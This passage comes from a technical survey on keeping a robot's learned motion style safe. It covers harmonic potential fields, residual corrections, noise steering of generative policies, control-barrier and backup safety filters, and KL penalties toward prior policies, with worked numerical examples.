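Coelho and colleagues kept a single field and let learning reshape it. They treated the grid as a network of resistors. If the link between cells $i$ and $j$ has conductance $g_{ij}$, each free cell takes a weighted average of its neighbours instead of the plain one:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\sum_j g_{ij}\,\phi_j}{\sum_j g_{ij}}.$$

As long as every conductance is positive, no free cell can have a lower potential than all its neighbours, so retuning never creates a local minimum. Every field produced during retuning leads a robot that follows it exactly to the goal without collisions. The potential is still a collision probability, but for a random walker that prefers links with high conductance.

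At each training step, the program computes how far the robot would travel from each cell to the goal under the current field, and the direction in which that distance falls fastest. It then adjusts the conductances so that the field points closer to that direction.

Coelho and colleagues tried the method on a 17 by 17 grid with an I-shaped obstacle, seeking to minimise the total travel distance from all starting cells. They began with equal conductances, which give the ordinary Dirichlet field. The first 140 steps produced 90% of the improvement, and after 400 steps the total distance was within 2.8% of the optimum. They suggest that the coarse grid may explain the remaining gap. Most of the final paths were straighter versions of the original ones, but some that began to the left of the obstacle now passed below it. Singh and colleagues' 6% concerns travel time and compares two trained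 agents, so it isn't comparable with this 2.8%.

Coelho and colleagues note that the improvement may require a smaller safety margin. This can happen in the corridor because a weak link to a wall acts partly like an insulator, which moves the robot's style from Dirichlet toward Neumann. In the 2-metre corridor with 10-centimetre cells, reducing the conductance of the links to both walls to about 7% of that of the other links gives nearly the same headings as the equal mixture, including 22.5 degrees a quarter of the way across.

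In a straight corridor, weakening the links to only one wall makes a robot in the middle drift toward that wall, which no mixture could make it do. The weaker the links, the closer it comes. Retuning therefore allows a wider range of styles than mixing. It also keeps the guarantee against collisions, but that guarantee holds equally whether the robot clears the wall by a metre or by one cell.

The width of the range depends on which features of the field the designer makes adjustable. Wang and colleagues adjust obstacle weights and also change how their method groups overlapping obstacles. Their algorithm searches for every distinct route around the obstacles that valid fields of this kind can produce, so a user can check whether the controller can follow a route before choosing it.

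### Later methods with proofs of safety

More recent methods start with a harmonic field and use learning to change it substantially. *Harmonic-Based Optimal Motion Planning in Constrained Workspaces Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combined harmonic fields with reinforcement learning and proved safety, convergence and optimality for a particular cost. In *Reactive optimal motion planning for a class of holonomic planar agents*, Rousseas, Bechlioulis and Kyriakopoulos (2024) start with a harmonic field that points inward at every wall. Their method calculates the cost of following the current field from each point, counting both the time spent far from the goal and the effort of moving. It then replaces the field with one that points in the direction in which this cost falls fastest, and repeats the process.

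The lowest-cost direction might lead into a wall, so within a set distance of the walls the program gradually blends in the previous field's direction. At the wall, it uses only the previous direction. Since the starting field points inward at the walls, every later field does too. Rousseas and colleagues prove that each new field still brings the robot to the goal. They also prove that the cost never rises from one round to the next if no outside force, such as a water current, pushes the robot.

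Away from the walls, training can remove most of the original style. In simulations, most of the final paths were no longer than those of RRT*, a standard planner that builds paths from random samples. But without a current, no amount of training changes the robot's heading at the wall.

The starting field also determines which side of an obstacle the robot passes. The method can't handle free-standing obstacles directly, so the program joins each one to the outer wall with a thin artificial barrier, placed along the line where the starting field divides into a left and a right route. Learning can't take the robot across this barrier, even if the route on the other side would be shorter. Rousseas and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly placed barrier makes the final paths worse. Coelho and colleagues' robot could change sides because their method kept the obstacle free-standing.

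The proofs also assume a complete map, a single fixed goal and a robot that reaches any commanded velocity instantly. Rousseas and colleagues leave robots with mass and limits on the commands to future work, so the gap that Singh and colleagues acknowledged remains.

*Harmonic Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Constrained Optimal Control with Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Mukherjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested a Dirichlet potential on several simulated vehicles, using it to choose commands directly, without learning. A vehicle is certain to avoid unsafe regions if, in every state, some available command keeps the potential from rising. A car may not always have such a command, because it must turn before it can move sideways. On a map with four small obstacles, no vehicle ended in an unsafe region. With two long obstacles, the car model under the basic harmonic controller ended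 in an unsafe region in 30 of 1,000 runs and failed to reach the goal in another 124.

Fawn and Scheutz (2025), in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, reversed the order of learning and design. They first trained a policy to move an object across an empty table, then placed obstacles on the table and computed a Dirichlet potential $V$ for the new layout. The robot carries out a learned velocity command $u$ only if

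$$\nabla V \cdot u \le -c\,V,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Otherwise the program substitutes the nearest command that satisfies the condition. This enforces descent on the potential directly, without retraining, and the learned style survives only where it is compatible with descent. Fawn and Scheutz demonstrated the method with a simulated robot arm as a proof of concept.

Their condition requires a minimum speed as well as a direction, and that speed rises as the field gets flatter. This may not matter in a space as small as a tabletop. In the 2-metre corridor, with $c$ equal to 1 per second, a robot five corridor widths from the goal would have to travel at more than 3 million metres per second.

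## Learned corrections and safety filters on top of a base controller

An agent that mixes two controllers can only produce commands that lie between theirs. Residual reinforcement learning gives it more freedom. The base controller keeps running unchanged, while a second policy learns a correction that the robot adds to each command:

$$a = \pi_{\text{base}}(s) + \pi_{\text{res}}(s), \qquad |\pi_{\text{res}}(s)| \le c.$$

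The cap $c$ limits each component of the correction. The robot behaves exactly like its base controller if $c$ is zero, while a very large $c$ lets the correction replace the base command with any other command.

The base can be a hand-built controller or a network that learned from demonstrations. In *Policy Decorator*, Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024) used two kinds of learned network on eight simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, pushing a chair and inserting a peg with 3 millimetres to spare. Such networks often fail because small errors add up until the robot is in a situation the demonstrations don't cover. A slight correction early on may prevent this.

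### Training the correction

In these experiments, the agent was rewarded only for completing the task. On a task that needs precision, adding random corrections ruins almost every attempt, so the agent gets almost no reward to learn from. Starting with corrections close to zero would help. Yuan and colleagues start with random corrections but get a similar effect by rarely using them at first. At each step, the agent adds the correction with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise follows the base policy alone. They raise $\epsilon$ steadily from 0 to 1 over 30,000 to 8 million steps, depending on the task. When it rose too quickly, training could fail completely.

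The other safeguard is the cap, which keeps the robot near a path that sometimes succeeds. With both safeguards, Yuan and colleagues brought the base policies close to perfect success on every task where the robot had direct measurements of its surroundings instead of camera images. One of those policies had originally inserted the peg in only 15% of attempts. Residual learning without either safeguard improved one kind of base policy on three of six tasks and did badly with the other kind.

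A cap that was too small could lower the final success rate, and one that was too large slowed learning. Between these extremes, the cap hardly affected final success. Caps from 0.1 to 0.5 led to similar success at pushing the chair, as did caps from 0.03 to 0.1 at stacking cubes. The largest chair cap lets the robot depart five times as far from the base policy as the smallest, so two designers could set very different limits on style and get similar success rates.

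Yuan and colleagues usually set the cap close to the size of the actions in the demonstrations and then adjust it slightly. They chose it to help the policy learn, but it also affected style. In their comparison of videos, the corrected policies kept the smooth movements of the base policies, whereas policies trained by reinforcement learning alone moved jerkily.

### How far a capped correction can move a habit

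As an illustration, suppose a base controller keeps a robot at a preferred clearance $d^*$ from a wall. Whenever the clearance $d$ is wrong, the controller moves the robot back at a speed proportional to the error, with gain $K$. Adding a correction $u$ gives

$$\frac{dd}{dt} = K(d^* - d) + u, \qquad |u| \le c.$$

The robot settles where the two terms cancel, at $d = d^* + u/K$, so the correction can shift its clearance by at most $c/K$. This limit is smaller when the base controller holds its preferred clearance more stiffly (larger $K$). If the cap $c$ is 0.1 metres per second, the largest shift is 0.1 metres when $K$ is 1 per second and 0.5 metres when $K$ is 0.2 per second.

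However, the robot needs time to get that far. If it passes a hazard in one second, the same capped correction moves it about 6 centimetres with the stiff controller and 9 with the loose one. Stiffness therefore matters much more in a long corridor than in a brief pass by a hazard.

A capped correction can move the robot much further off centre under the Neumann potential field than under the Dirichlet one. In the 2-metre corridor, a Dirichlet robot travelling at 1 metre per second returns to the middle with a gain $K$ of about 1.6 per second, so a correction capped at 0.1 metres per second can hold it only about 6 centimetres off centre. The Neumann field doesn't steer the robot towards any particular clearance in a straight corridor, so $K$ is zero and the same correction could take the robot from one side to the other in about 20 seconds.

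Even when a cap limits the command, a small correction can sometimes change the manner of a whole movement, for example by determining whether a finger touches a pen. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPSer*, trained robot hands to spin pens in three stages. In the last stage, they kept a base policy fixed and learned short sequences of corrections to its commands. They coordinated these corrections across the joints because uncoordinated ones might break a critical contact between finger and pen. The three stages together raised average success on ten tasks from 0% to 98%. On one task, training on the real hand also led to a new move, in which the pen turned halfway around on the middle fingernail before passing to the next gap between the fingers.

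### Steering the noise of a frozen policy

Generative base policies, such as diffusion and flow-matching policies, allow another kind of correction. They start from random numbers and turn them into an action through a series of small steps. In flow matching, a network learns from demonstrations which way each step should go. The same situation can lead to different actions because the starting numbers differ. These numbers come from a fixed distribution called the noise prior, which is not the same as a prior over actions.

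In noise steering, a learned policy chooses the starting numbers and the network stays frozen. If the demonstrators sometimes passed a pillar half a metre to its left and sometimes half a metre to its right, noise steering could make the robot always go right. It could not easily make the robot pass at 10 centimetres, because nobody demonstrated that. Both points hold only if the chosen numbers resemble those used in training, since the network's output for other inputs is unpredictable. A small additive correction can reduce the clearance a little, but it usually can't move the robot to the other side.

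Su, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *RFS*, combined the two in a method called residual flow steering, where one learned policy chooses both the noise and a correction. They tested it on six simulated tasks for a robot arm with a multi-fingered hand, after training a base policy on about 400 demonstrations per task. They also ran two methods that only add corrections (Policy Decorator and ResiP) and one that only steers the noise (DSRL). These are the average success rates, with two of the individual tasks:

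| Method | What learning can change | All six tasks | Stacking | Push-to-grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Nothing | 25% | 6% | 13% |
| Policy Decorator | A capped correction | 29% | 0% | 18% |
| ResiP | A correction | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| DSRL | The starting noise | 48% | 14% | 43% |
| Residual flow steering | Both | 86% | 95% | 72% |

ResiP did much better than noise steering at stacking, which needs precision, but worse at push-to-grasp, where the robot has to push an object into position before picking it up. This fits Su and colleagues' view that corrections refine a movement locally while noise steering switches between broader ways of doing the task. They also tried reinforcement learning on the generative policy itself, which lets learning change more of the policy but was no more successful than changing less of it. The better of two such methods averaged 41%, and the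 other 18%, less than the untrained base.

Policy Decorator's result is surprisingly poor, given that Yuan and colleagues had used it to raise a base policy's success rate from 15% to nearly perfect. The tasks were different, and Su and colleagues were running a competitor's method, so the comparison may understate what capped corrections can do. The gap between the methods was smaller on a real robot handling objects not used in training. Corrections alone succeeded in 36% of pick-and-place trials, noise steering alone in 60%, and the two combined in 70%.

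The combination lets an agent adjust its style slightly around each demonstrated way of acting. For example, it could pass the pillar on whichever side earns more reward, then slightly adjust its distance from the pillar. It cannot move in a way that is far from every demonstration unless a small correction happens to have a large effect, as with the pen.

### Weighting the base controller by uncertainty

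A fixed cap treats familiar and unfamiliar situations alike. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, instead let the base controller's influence depend on how uncertain the learned policy is. Each of the two supplies an average action $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the robot draws its action from a distribution centred on

$$\mu = \frac{\sigma_{\text{base}}^2\,\mu_{\text{learned}} + \sigma_{\text{learned}}^2\,\mu_{\text{base}}}{\sigma_{\text{base}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{learned}}^2}.$$

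Whichever is less certain, the learned policy or the base controller, gets less weight. To estimate the learned policy's uncertainty, Rana and colleagues train ten policies at once. The variance grows when the ten disagree, as they tend to in situations they have not experienced. The base controller's variance is mostly chosen by the designer.

For example, suppose that near a wall the base command is to move away at 0.4 metres per second, the learned command is to stay at the same distance, and the base controller's standard deviation is 0.5. In a familiar place, where the learned policy's standard deviation is 0.1, the robot moves away at less than 2 centimetres per second. In an unfamiliar place, where the learned policy's standard deviation is 1, it moves away at 32 centimetres per second. The robot therefore becomes less cautious near walls as it gains experience, and more cautious again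 when its surroundings change.

Rana and colleagues tested this on a simulated mobile robot, with a Khatib-style potential field as the base controller. The policy learned with fusion performed 116% better than the base controller, compared with 95% for residual learning and 21% for training with a KL penalty toward the base. In a second task, a robot arm had to reach a target while keeping its joints in positions from which it could move easily. Fusion improved on the base controller by 282% and residual learning by 110%.

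Those figures for fusion come from running the learned policy without the base controller. The base steered the robot toward useful experience during training but did not limit what it finally learned. The base controller's standard deviation determined how strongly it steered, and training worked best at values between 0.5 and 1. At much lower values, the agent learned nothing because the base dominated and the agent got too little experience of its own actions. It also learned nothing at values above 1, where the base had too little influence to help.

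In one navigation test with a fixed start and goal, the fusion robot finished its training without a collision, while the robots trained by the other methods that used the base controller all had several. When Rana and colleagues moved a trained robot to a new arena, its uncertainty rose and it behaved more like the potential field again until it had learned the new layout. This protects the robot only if the base controller is cautious. A simpler base that drove straight at the goal also sped up learning, but it was prone to hitting obstacles. Disagreement among the ten policies measures unfamiliarity, not danger, and policies that learned from the same experience can all make the same mistake.

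### Safety filters and approach speed

A safety filter checks each of the learner's commands just before the robot carries it out and replaces any that fail a safety condition, so it works the same way whatever policy produced the command.

Many filters use a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, use the common condition that $h$ may not fall faster than $\alpha h$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ is the distance $d$ to an obstacle, this becomes

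$$\frac{dd}{dt} \ge -\alpha d.$$

The robot's speed toward the obstacle can be at most $\alpha$ times its distance from it. At 2 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second if $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second, and 4 metres per second if $\alpha$ is 2. The limit shrinks as the robot gets closer to the obstacle, so the robot never reaches it. Going from 2 metres to half a metre takes at least 2.8 seconds if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and at least 0.7 seconds if $\alpha$ is 2.

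Like Fawn and Scheutz's filter, this one replaces a command that breaks the limit with the nearest one that respects it. The designer's choice of $\alpha$ therefore puts a hard limit on approach speed but has much less influence on clearance. A Neumann robot that runs along a straight wall 1 centimetre away isn't approaching it, so the filter leaves its style unchanged, whatever $\alpha$ is. To enforce a minimum clearance, the designer would have to enlarge the obstacles here too. The filter also permits standing still, which Fawn and Scheutz's condition does not.

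For a robot with mass, the condition may be impossible to satisfy. A robot moving at the speed limit must decelerate at $\alpha^2 d$ to stay within it. At 2 metres from the wall, this is 0.5 metres per second squared for the lower $\alpha$ and 8 for the higher one. A robot that can brake at only 1 metre per second squared could enter the zone at 4 metres per second, which the higher $\alpha$ permits, and then hit the wall.

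### Why a cautious backup makes a cautious robot

One solution is to build the filter around a backup manoeuvre that is known to work, such as braking to a halt or pulling into a side room. Before the robot carries out a learned command, the filter simulates the robot following that command and then switching to the backup. The filter allows the command if the backup would bring the robot to a safe resting place without a collision.

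The backup then affects the robot's behaviour even when the robot never uses it. Suppose the backup brakes at a constant rate $b$. The robot has to be able to stop within its distance $d$ from the wall, which limits its speed to $\sqrt{2bd}$. At 2 metres from the wall, a gentle backup that brakes at 1 metre per second squared allows a speed of 2 metres per second, and a hard one that brakes at 4 metres per second squared allows 4 metres per second. With the gentle backup, the robot can approach at only half the speed, even though its brakes and learned policy are the same.

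*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem "safety evaluation on backup". The researchers simulated a robot in a narrow hallway, where an obstacle as wide as the hallway kept sweeping through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup was to hide in a pocket in the side wall. Two of the three filters they compared, Backup CBF and model predictive shielding, left the original command unchanged only 28.8% and 55.3% of the time, respectively. Both filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket, and it never reached its goal.

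The third filter, gatekeeper (2023), checks whether the backup would work at many possible switching times, up to 10 seconds ahead. Model predictive shielding checks only one control interval ahead, a tenth of a second in this test. A robot that has left the pocket may be too far away to return safely but still have time to reach the goal, where it can also stay safely. Gatekeeper can find this option because it simulates the original path far enough ahead. It left the original command in place 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached the goal.

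The same problem appeared on a simulated highway. The car's own lane was clear, but its backup maneuver was a lane change, and another vehicle was in the way. Backup CBF and model predictive shielding made the car change lanes unnecessarily, while gatekeeper let it drive straight in every trial. Kim and colleagues point out that gatekeeper still depends on the quality of the backup. With a poor backup, the robot can recover from fewer states, no matter when it switches to it.

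Another remedy is to give the filter several manoeuvres to choose from, including continuing with the original policy. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, did this for a simulated delivery robot in hospital corridors. Stretchers that filled the corridor came toward the robot faster than it could drive, so it could not pass or outrun them and had to enter a room and wait. Their filter succeeded in 86 of 100 cases, compared with at most 14 for filters with a single backup manoeuvre.

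Two other filters had the same set of manoeuvres, including the original path, but one succeeded in no cases and the other in only one, so testing the original path doesn't explain this result. Both picked the option that changed the current command least, which kept the robot on its route until it was too late to turn off. The successful filter picked the option that left the widest choice of commands. One of the unsuccessful filters matched it on a simulated icy road, where neither failed, so the best rule may depend on the situation. Still, the hospital result is a reason not to judge a filter by how rarely it intervenes. The new filter's guarantee is also weaker in general, because the filter simulates only a few seconds ahead and doesn't require each manoeuvre to end somewhere permanently safe.

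### Training with the filter in place

Filters can also make a robot get stuck. If the goal is directly behind a round obstacle and the learned command is to drive straight at the goal, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle. That is the whole command, so the robot stops. This stopping point is much like the local minimum in Khatib's potentials, but the original controller did not have it.

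Chen and colleagues address the problem of stuck robots by training the controller and the filter together. They simulate the filtered robot from many starting points, measure how far it stays from the goal, and adjust the controller to reduce that distance. On a map with five elliptical obstacles, the untrained system had three stopping points that drew in nearby robots. After training, the stopping points that remained no longer held robots, and every simulated run reached the goal. The tests used simple two-dimensional robots that could change velocity instantly. There was no backup manoeuvre, so the method does not address the problem of an overcautious backup.

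Training with a filter can also change how the filter affects style. Chen and colleagues let training adjust $\alpha$ along with the controller and required only that it stay positive. The filter still prevents collisions for any positive $\alpha$, but training can raise the speed at which the robot may approach an obstacle. A designer who picked $\alpha$ to make the robot approach slowly would have to keep it fixed during training.

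## Penalties for departing from a prior policy

A cap on a learned correction stops it at a fixed distance from the base controller, whereas a penalty puts a price on every departure. Designers usually set this price with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, with prior $\pi_0$ and trained policy $\pi$, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

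The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the prior, averaged over the actions the trained policy takes. It is zero if the two policies agree, and infinite if the trained policy ever takes an action to which the prior gives no probability.

Suppose a robot's prior keeps well away from a pillar 95% of the time and passes close to it 5% of the time. A trained policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.83 from that prior. If the prior passed close only once in a million times, the same policy's divergence would be 6.2.

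### The objective and its solution

The agent maximises its expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Define a new distribution

$$p(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

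When the objective $J(\pi)$ is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the prior, it can be rewritten as $J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$. Here $p$ is the policy that gives each action a probability proportional to its prior probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z$ is the normalising constant. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is $p$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret such training as updating a prior on evidence, with the reward as the evidence.

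Now suppose the close pass earns 1 more reward than the wide berth. The robot then passes close 12.5% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 89% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. The two options are equally likely at $\beta = 0.34$. If the prior probability of a close pass is one in a million, $\beta$ has to fall to 0.072 to make them equally likely, and at $\beta = 0.2$ the robot passes close less than 0.02% of the time. If the prior probability is zero, the robot never passes close, however small $\beta$ is. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

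GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. One good outcome earned 0.75 and another earned 1, but the prior made the first about seven times as likely. The formula predicts that the preference switches at a $\beta$ of about 0.132, and the trained policies switched somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

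When a choice affects what happens later, the same formula holds with $r$ replaced by the total reward the agent can expect from then on, minus the penalties it will incur. Penalties therefore add up over a sustained change of habit. Suppose that following a wall for ten steps requires an action with prior probability one half at each step. The total penalty is $6.9\beta$, ten times the penalty for a single such departure. Unless the reward also accumulates step by step, the penalty discourages a sustained change of habit more than a single departure.

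### Equal rewards preserve the prior's ratio

Dividing the solution for one action by the solution for another gives

$$\frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi(a_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(a_1)}{\pi_0(a_2)}\;e^{\,(r(a_1)-r(a_2))/\beta}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is the same as under the prior, whatever $\beta$ is. This is the formula's most important consequence for style, because it means that when different ways of doing a task earn the same reward, training doesn't change their relative probabilities, at least at the optimum.

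In the earlier corridor example, the agent starts with probabilities of 0.6 for the middle route, 0.2 for the wall route and 0.2 for a crash. With a penalty and $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy takes the middle route 74.9% of the time and the wall route 25.0%, and crashes 0.2% of the time. The middle route is still three times as likely as the wall route, whereas training without a penalty made this ratio grow, so the penalty preserves the less common style as well as the dominant one.

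Dymetman shows that with a pass-or-fail reward, as $\beta$ shrinks, the best policy approaches the prior with its failures removed and the relative probabilities of its successes unchanged. With no penalty, all policies that always succeed score equally, including one that repeats a single successful behaviour forever. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training for expected reward itself narrows behaviour in this way, even when exploration is adequate, and that a KL penalty only counteracts the narrowing.

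When $\beta$ is small, the prior has almost no influence on the choice between behaviours whose rewards differ even slightly, but it still determines how often each occurs when their rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one of two behaviours that are equally likely under the prior more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If the robot's two ways of passing the pillar earn the same reward, a designer would have to add a bonus of $2.9\beta$ for the close pass to make them equally common. GX-Chen and colleagues propose bonuses of this kind to keep a trained model's successful outputs diverse.

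### When manner affects success

A reward for success can still change style if some styles succeed more often than others. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, derived a formula for this while studying why language models trained on checkable answers respond less to an assigned persona. If style $s$ leads to a correct answer with probability $\mu(s)$ under the prior, its share after training is

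$$\pi(s) \propto \pi_0(s)\,\big[1 + (e^{1/\beta}-1)\,\mu(s)\big].$$

However small $\beta$ is, a style that succeeds twice as often as another can at most double its relative weight, because the model can learn to give correct answers in both styles and doesn't have to abandon either.

The same difference in success rates can leave a style almost untouched or nearly eliminate it, depending on whether the agent can learn to avoid the failures without changing its style. Suppose a robot's wide berth succeeds 99% of the time and its close pass 90%. If the failures come from the robot's own choices, such as turning too early, training can remove them within each style. The wide berth then goes from 19 times as likely as the close pass to at most 20.9 times. If random gusts cause the failures instead, the close pass has an expected reward that is 0.09 lower. With $\beta = 0.01$, this multiplies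 the original ratio of 19 by about 8,000.

### Human driving as a prior

*SPACeR* (2025) points out that rewards for reaching goals and avoiding collisions do not guarantee human-like driving, so it adds a KL penalty for departing from a model of human drivers. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured how little human data this requires. Their simulated drivers received a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. All road users in a scene ran the same policy. The prior was trained by behavioural cloning on recorded human driving. The policy started from random behaviour, so the prior could affect it only through the penalty.

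The researchers then put the trained driver among vehicles that replayed recorded human trips. Without the penalty, it caused a collision in 2.1% of the scenes. A prior from three hours of driving reduced this to 0.6%, and one from half an hour reduced it to 0.7%. The share of collisions severe enough to change a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. In the videos, the penalised drivers also kept larger following distances and yielded at intersections.

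Trips lengthened from 38 steps to 64 on average. The reward still favoured speed somewhat, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more than a late one, so the penalised drivers' pace was a compromise between this incentive and the prior's human tempo. They drove much better than the prior, so training had corrected many of the clone's mistakes while keeping some of its manner. However, the penalty raised the share of scenes in which they left the road from 0.6% to 1.2%. Unlike real vehicles, the replayed ones could not react to the trained driver.

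Cornelisse and colleagues used the divergence in the reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the prior's actions instead of the trained policy's. This version mainly penalises a policy for giving up things the prior does. GX-Chen and colleagues derive its solution:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a)}{\Lambda - r(a)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards still preserve the prior's ratio. In the pillar example with $\beta = 0.2$, the robot passes close 81% of the time, not far from the 89% under the usual penalty. The difference appears when the prior never passes close. The usual penalty then rules the close pass out, whereas under the reversed one the robot would pass close 80% of the time. A designer who relies on a prior to keep an agent away from some dangerous action should check which version the training program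 uses.

### What the prior can see

A prior can only encode habits that depend on information it receives. Tirumala and colleagues showed this in 2020 with learned priors. While an agent practised a range of tasks, a second network learned to predict the agent's actions from only part of what the agent could observe, and this network served as the prior in the penalty. If it had received everything, it would have copied the agent, and the penalty would have had no useful effect. With less information, it had to learn behaviour that was reasonable whatever the missing facts were.

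In one task, a simulated four-legged walker had to push a box to one target and then go to another. A prior given information only about the walker's own body learned to roam. When it also received the box's position, it learned to push the box around, and when it received the targets' positions instead, it learned to head for the targets. The agent learned fastest with the prior given body and box information. Many agents trained without a suitable prior learned only the easier half of the task, walking to a target.

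A prior that receives only a robot's joint readings can pass on a gait, but to pass on a habit of keeping away from walls, it also needs some measure of the distance to them. If it receives that measure but not the goal, it can pass on the same clearance when the destination changes.

Memory matters in a similar way. Tirumala and colleagues trained priors on a task in which a simulated point visited targets in sequence, with some orders more common than others. A prior with memory learned the common orders, while one without memory visited the targets roughly evenly. On a new task with one fixed sequence of four targets, the prior with memory earned an average of 82.00 before any further training, compared with 33.94 for the one without. Both sped up learning, but the prior with memory did so more. The new sequence was common in the original task, so the habit of following the old orders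 helped. It might have been a handicap if the sequence had been rare.

Another transfer test compared freezing a low-level controller with penalising changes to it. The walker had to run down a corridor and jump a gap of varying width. In one design, a new high-level policy gave commands to a frozen low-level controller that had learned to walk on an earlier task. In the other, the low-level controller could also change, with a penalty for departing from the old one. The old movements were enough for small gaps, but only the controller that could change learned to jump gaps of every width, and it performed better in the end.

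### False certainty away from the demonstrations

The narrower a prior is, the more strongly it holds an agent. Suppose the prior's clearance from a wall follows a bell curve centred on 50 centimetres, and the reward rises by 1 for every 10 centimetres closer. With $\beta = 1$ and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the best policy has an average clearance of 40 centimetres. With a standard deviation of 5 centimetres the average is 47.5, and with 1 centimetre it is 49.9. The shift is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a prior that is narrow without good reason can keep the agent close to a poor action.

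Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that this happens to priors fitted to a few demonstrations. A neural network trained to copy an expert outputs an average action $\mu_0$ and a variance $\sigma_0^2$ for every state. Training rewards accuracy only in the states that the expert visited. Elsewhere the network's variance should be large, because it has no evidence there, but Rudner and colleagues found that it collapsed toward zero. The penalty's pull on an action $a$ is proportional to

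$$\frac{a - \mu_0}{\sigma_0^2},$$

so it becomes enormous in the very states where $\mu_0$ is a guess. For a robot with careful demonstrators, those may include the states closest to a hazard, since the demonstrators stayed away from them.

To isolate the effect of a prior's certainty, one experiment compared priors that had the same average actions and differed only in variance. Those average actions were good enough to reach 60% of the best performance. At smaller variances, the gradients exploded and learning slowed or failed.

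The remedy was to replace the neural network prior with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In one test, a simulated five-fingered hand had to unlatch and open a door, given 25 demonstrations and a reward only for success. With the new prior, it reached a stable success rate of 90% within 100,000 steps, while the previous best method, AWAC, needed four times as many. Another comparison on this task used priors with the same average actions that differed only in variance. Following those average actions without further training opened the door about 80% of the time. Training with variances from neural networks lowered the success rate to at most 20%, while training with the Gaussian process's variance raised it to nearly 100%.

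The networks in that comparison already had a minimum variance, and it didn't solve the problem. Using the disagreement among several networks didn't solve it either. This is a reason for some caution about Bayesian controller fusion, although Rana and colleagues used such disagreement to judge the learned policy, not the prior.

On a simulated running task, a Gaussian process fitted to one demonstration worked as well as one fitted to 15. The main drawback is the extra computation. With 15,000 data points, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

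The remedy loosens the prior's constraint in unfamiliar states, which helps the agent learn. It doesn't extend the demonstrators' caution to those states. The agent's behaviour there depends on the reward and its own exploration, so a designer who wants caution near a hazard that the demonstrations don't cover has to provide it another way, such as with a safety filter.

### The optimum and what training reaches

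The equal-reward result describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Dymetman gives a small example with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence succeeds if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences succeed. The trained model generated each symbol after the first based only on the one before it, so it had no access to the first symbol when generating the third. At $\beta = 0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by repeating the previous symbol. At $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% on 000 alone. The prior with its failures removed would have given about 49% to the six successful sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, which the model rarely produced.

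A model with enough memory to represent the ideal solution also collapsed at small values of $\beta$, because the steep early gain from succeeding at all dominated its training. So lowering $\beta$ to get more reward can eliminate the less common styles that should survive according to the formula.

Too strong a penalty keeps the agent from improving on its prior. In Rana and colleagues' navigation test, the robot with a KL penalty stayed near the path of its potential-field controller. It had fewer collisions than most of the alternatives but improved little, and on the robot-arm task the same method learned nothing. One response is to anneal the penalty, or reduce it gradually during training, but Rana and colleagues note that the right rate is hard to choose.

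Developers can also replace the prior in the penalty with a recent copy of the trained policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this method for language models whose progress has stalled. If training reaches the optimum each time, one replacement has the same effect as halving $\beta$, and two have the same effect as dividing it by three. With $\beta = 1$, the robot that began with a 5% chance of passing close would have a 12.5% chance after the first round of training, 28% after one replacement and 51% after two. $\beta$ stays the same throughout, but the penalty no longer keeps the robot close to its original behaviour. Behaviours with equal rewards would still keep the original ratio between their probabilities.

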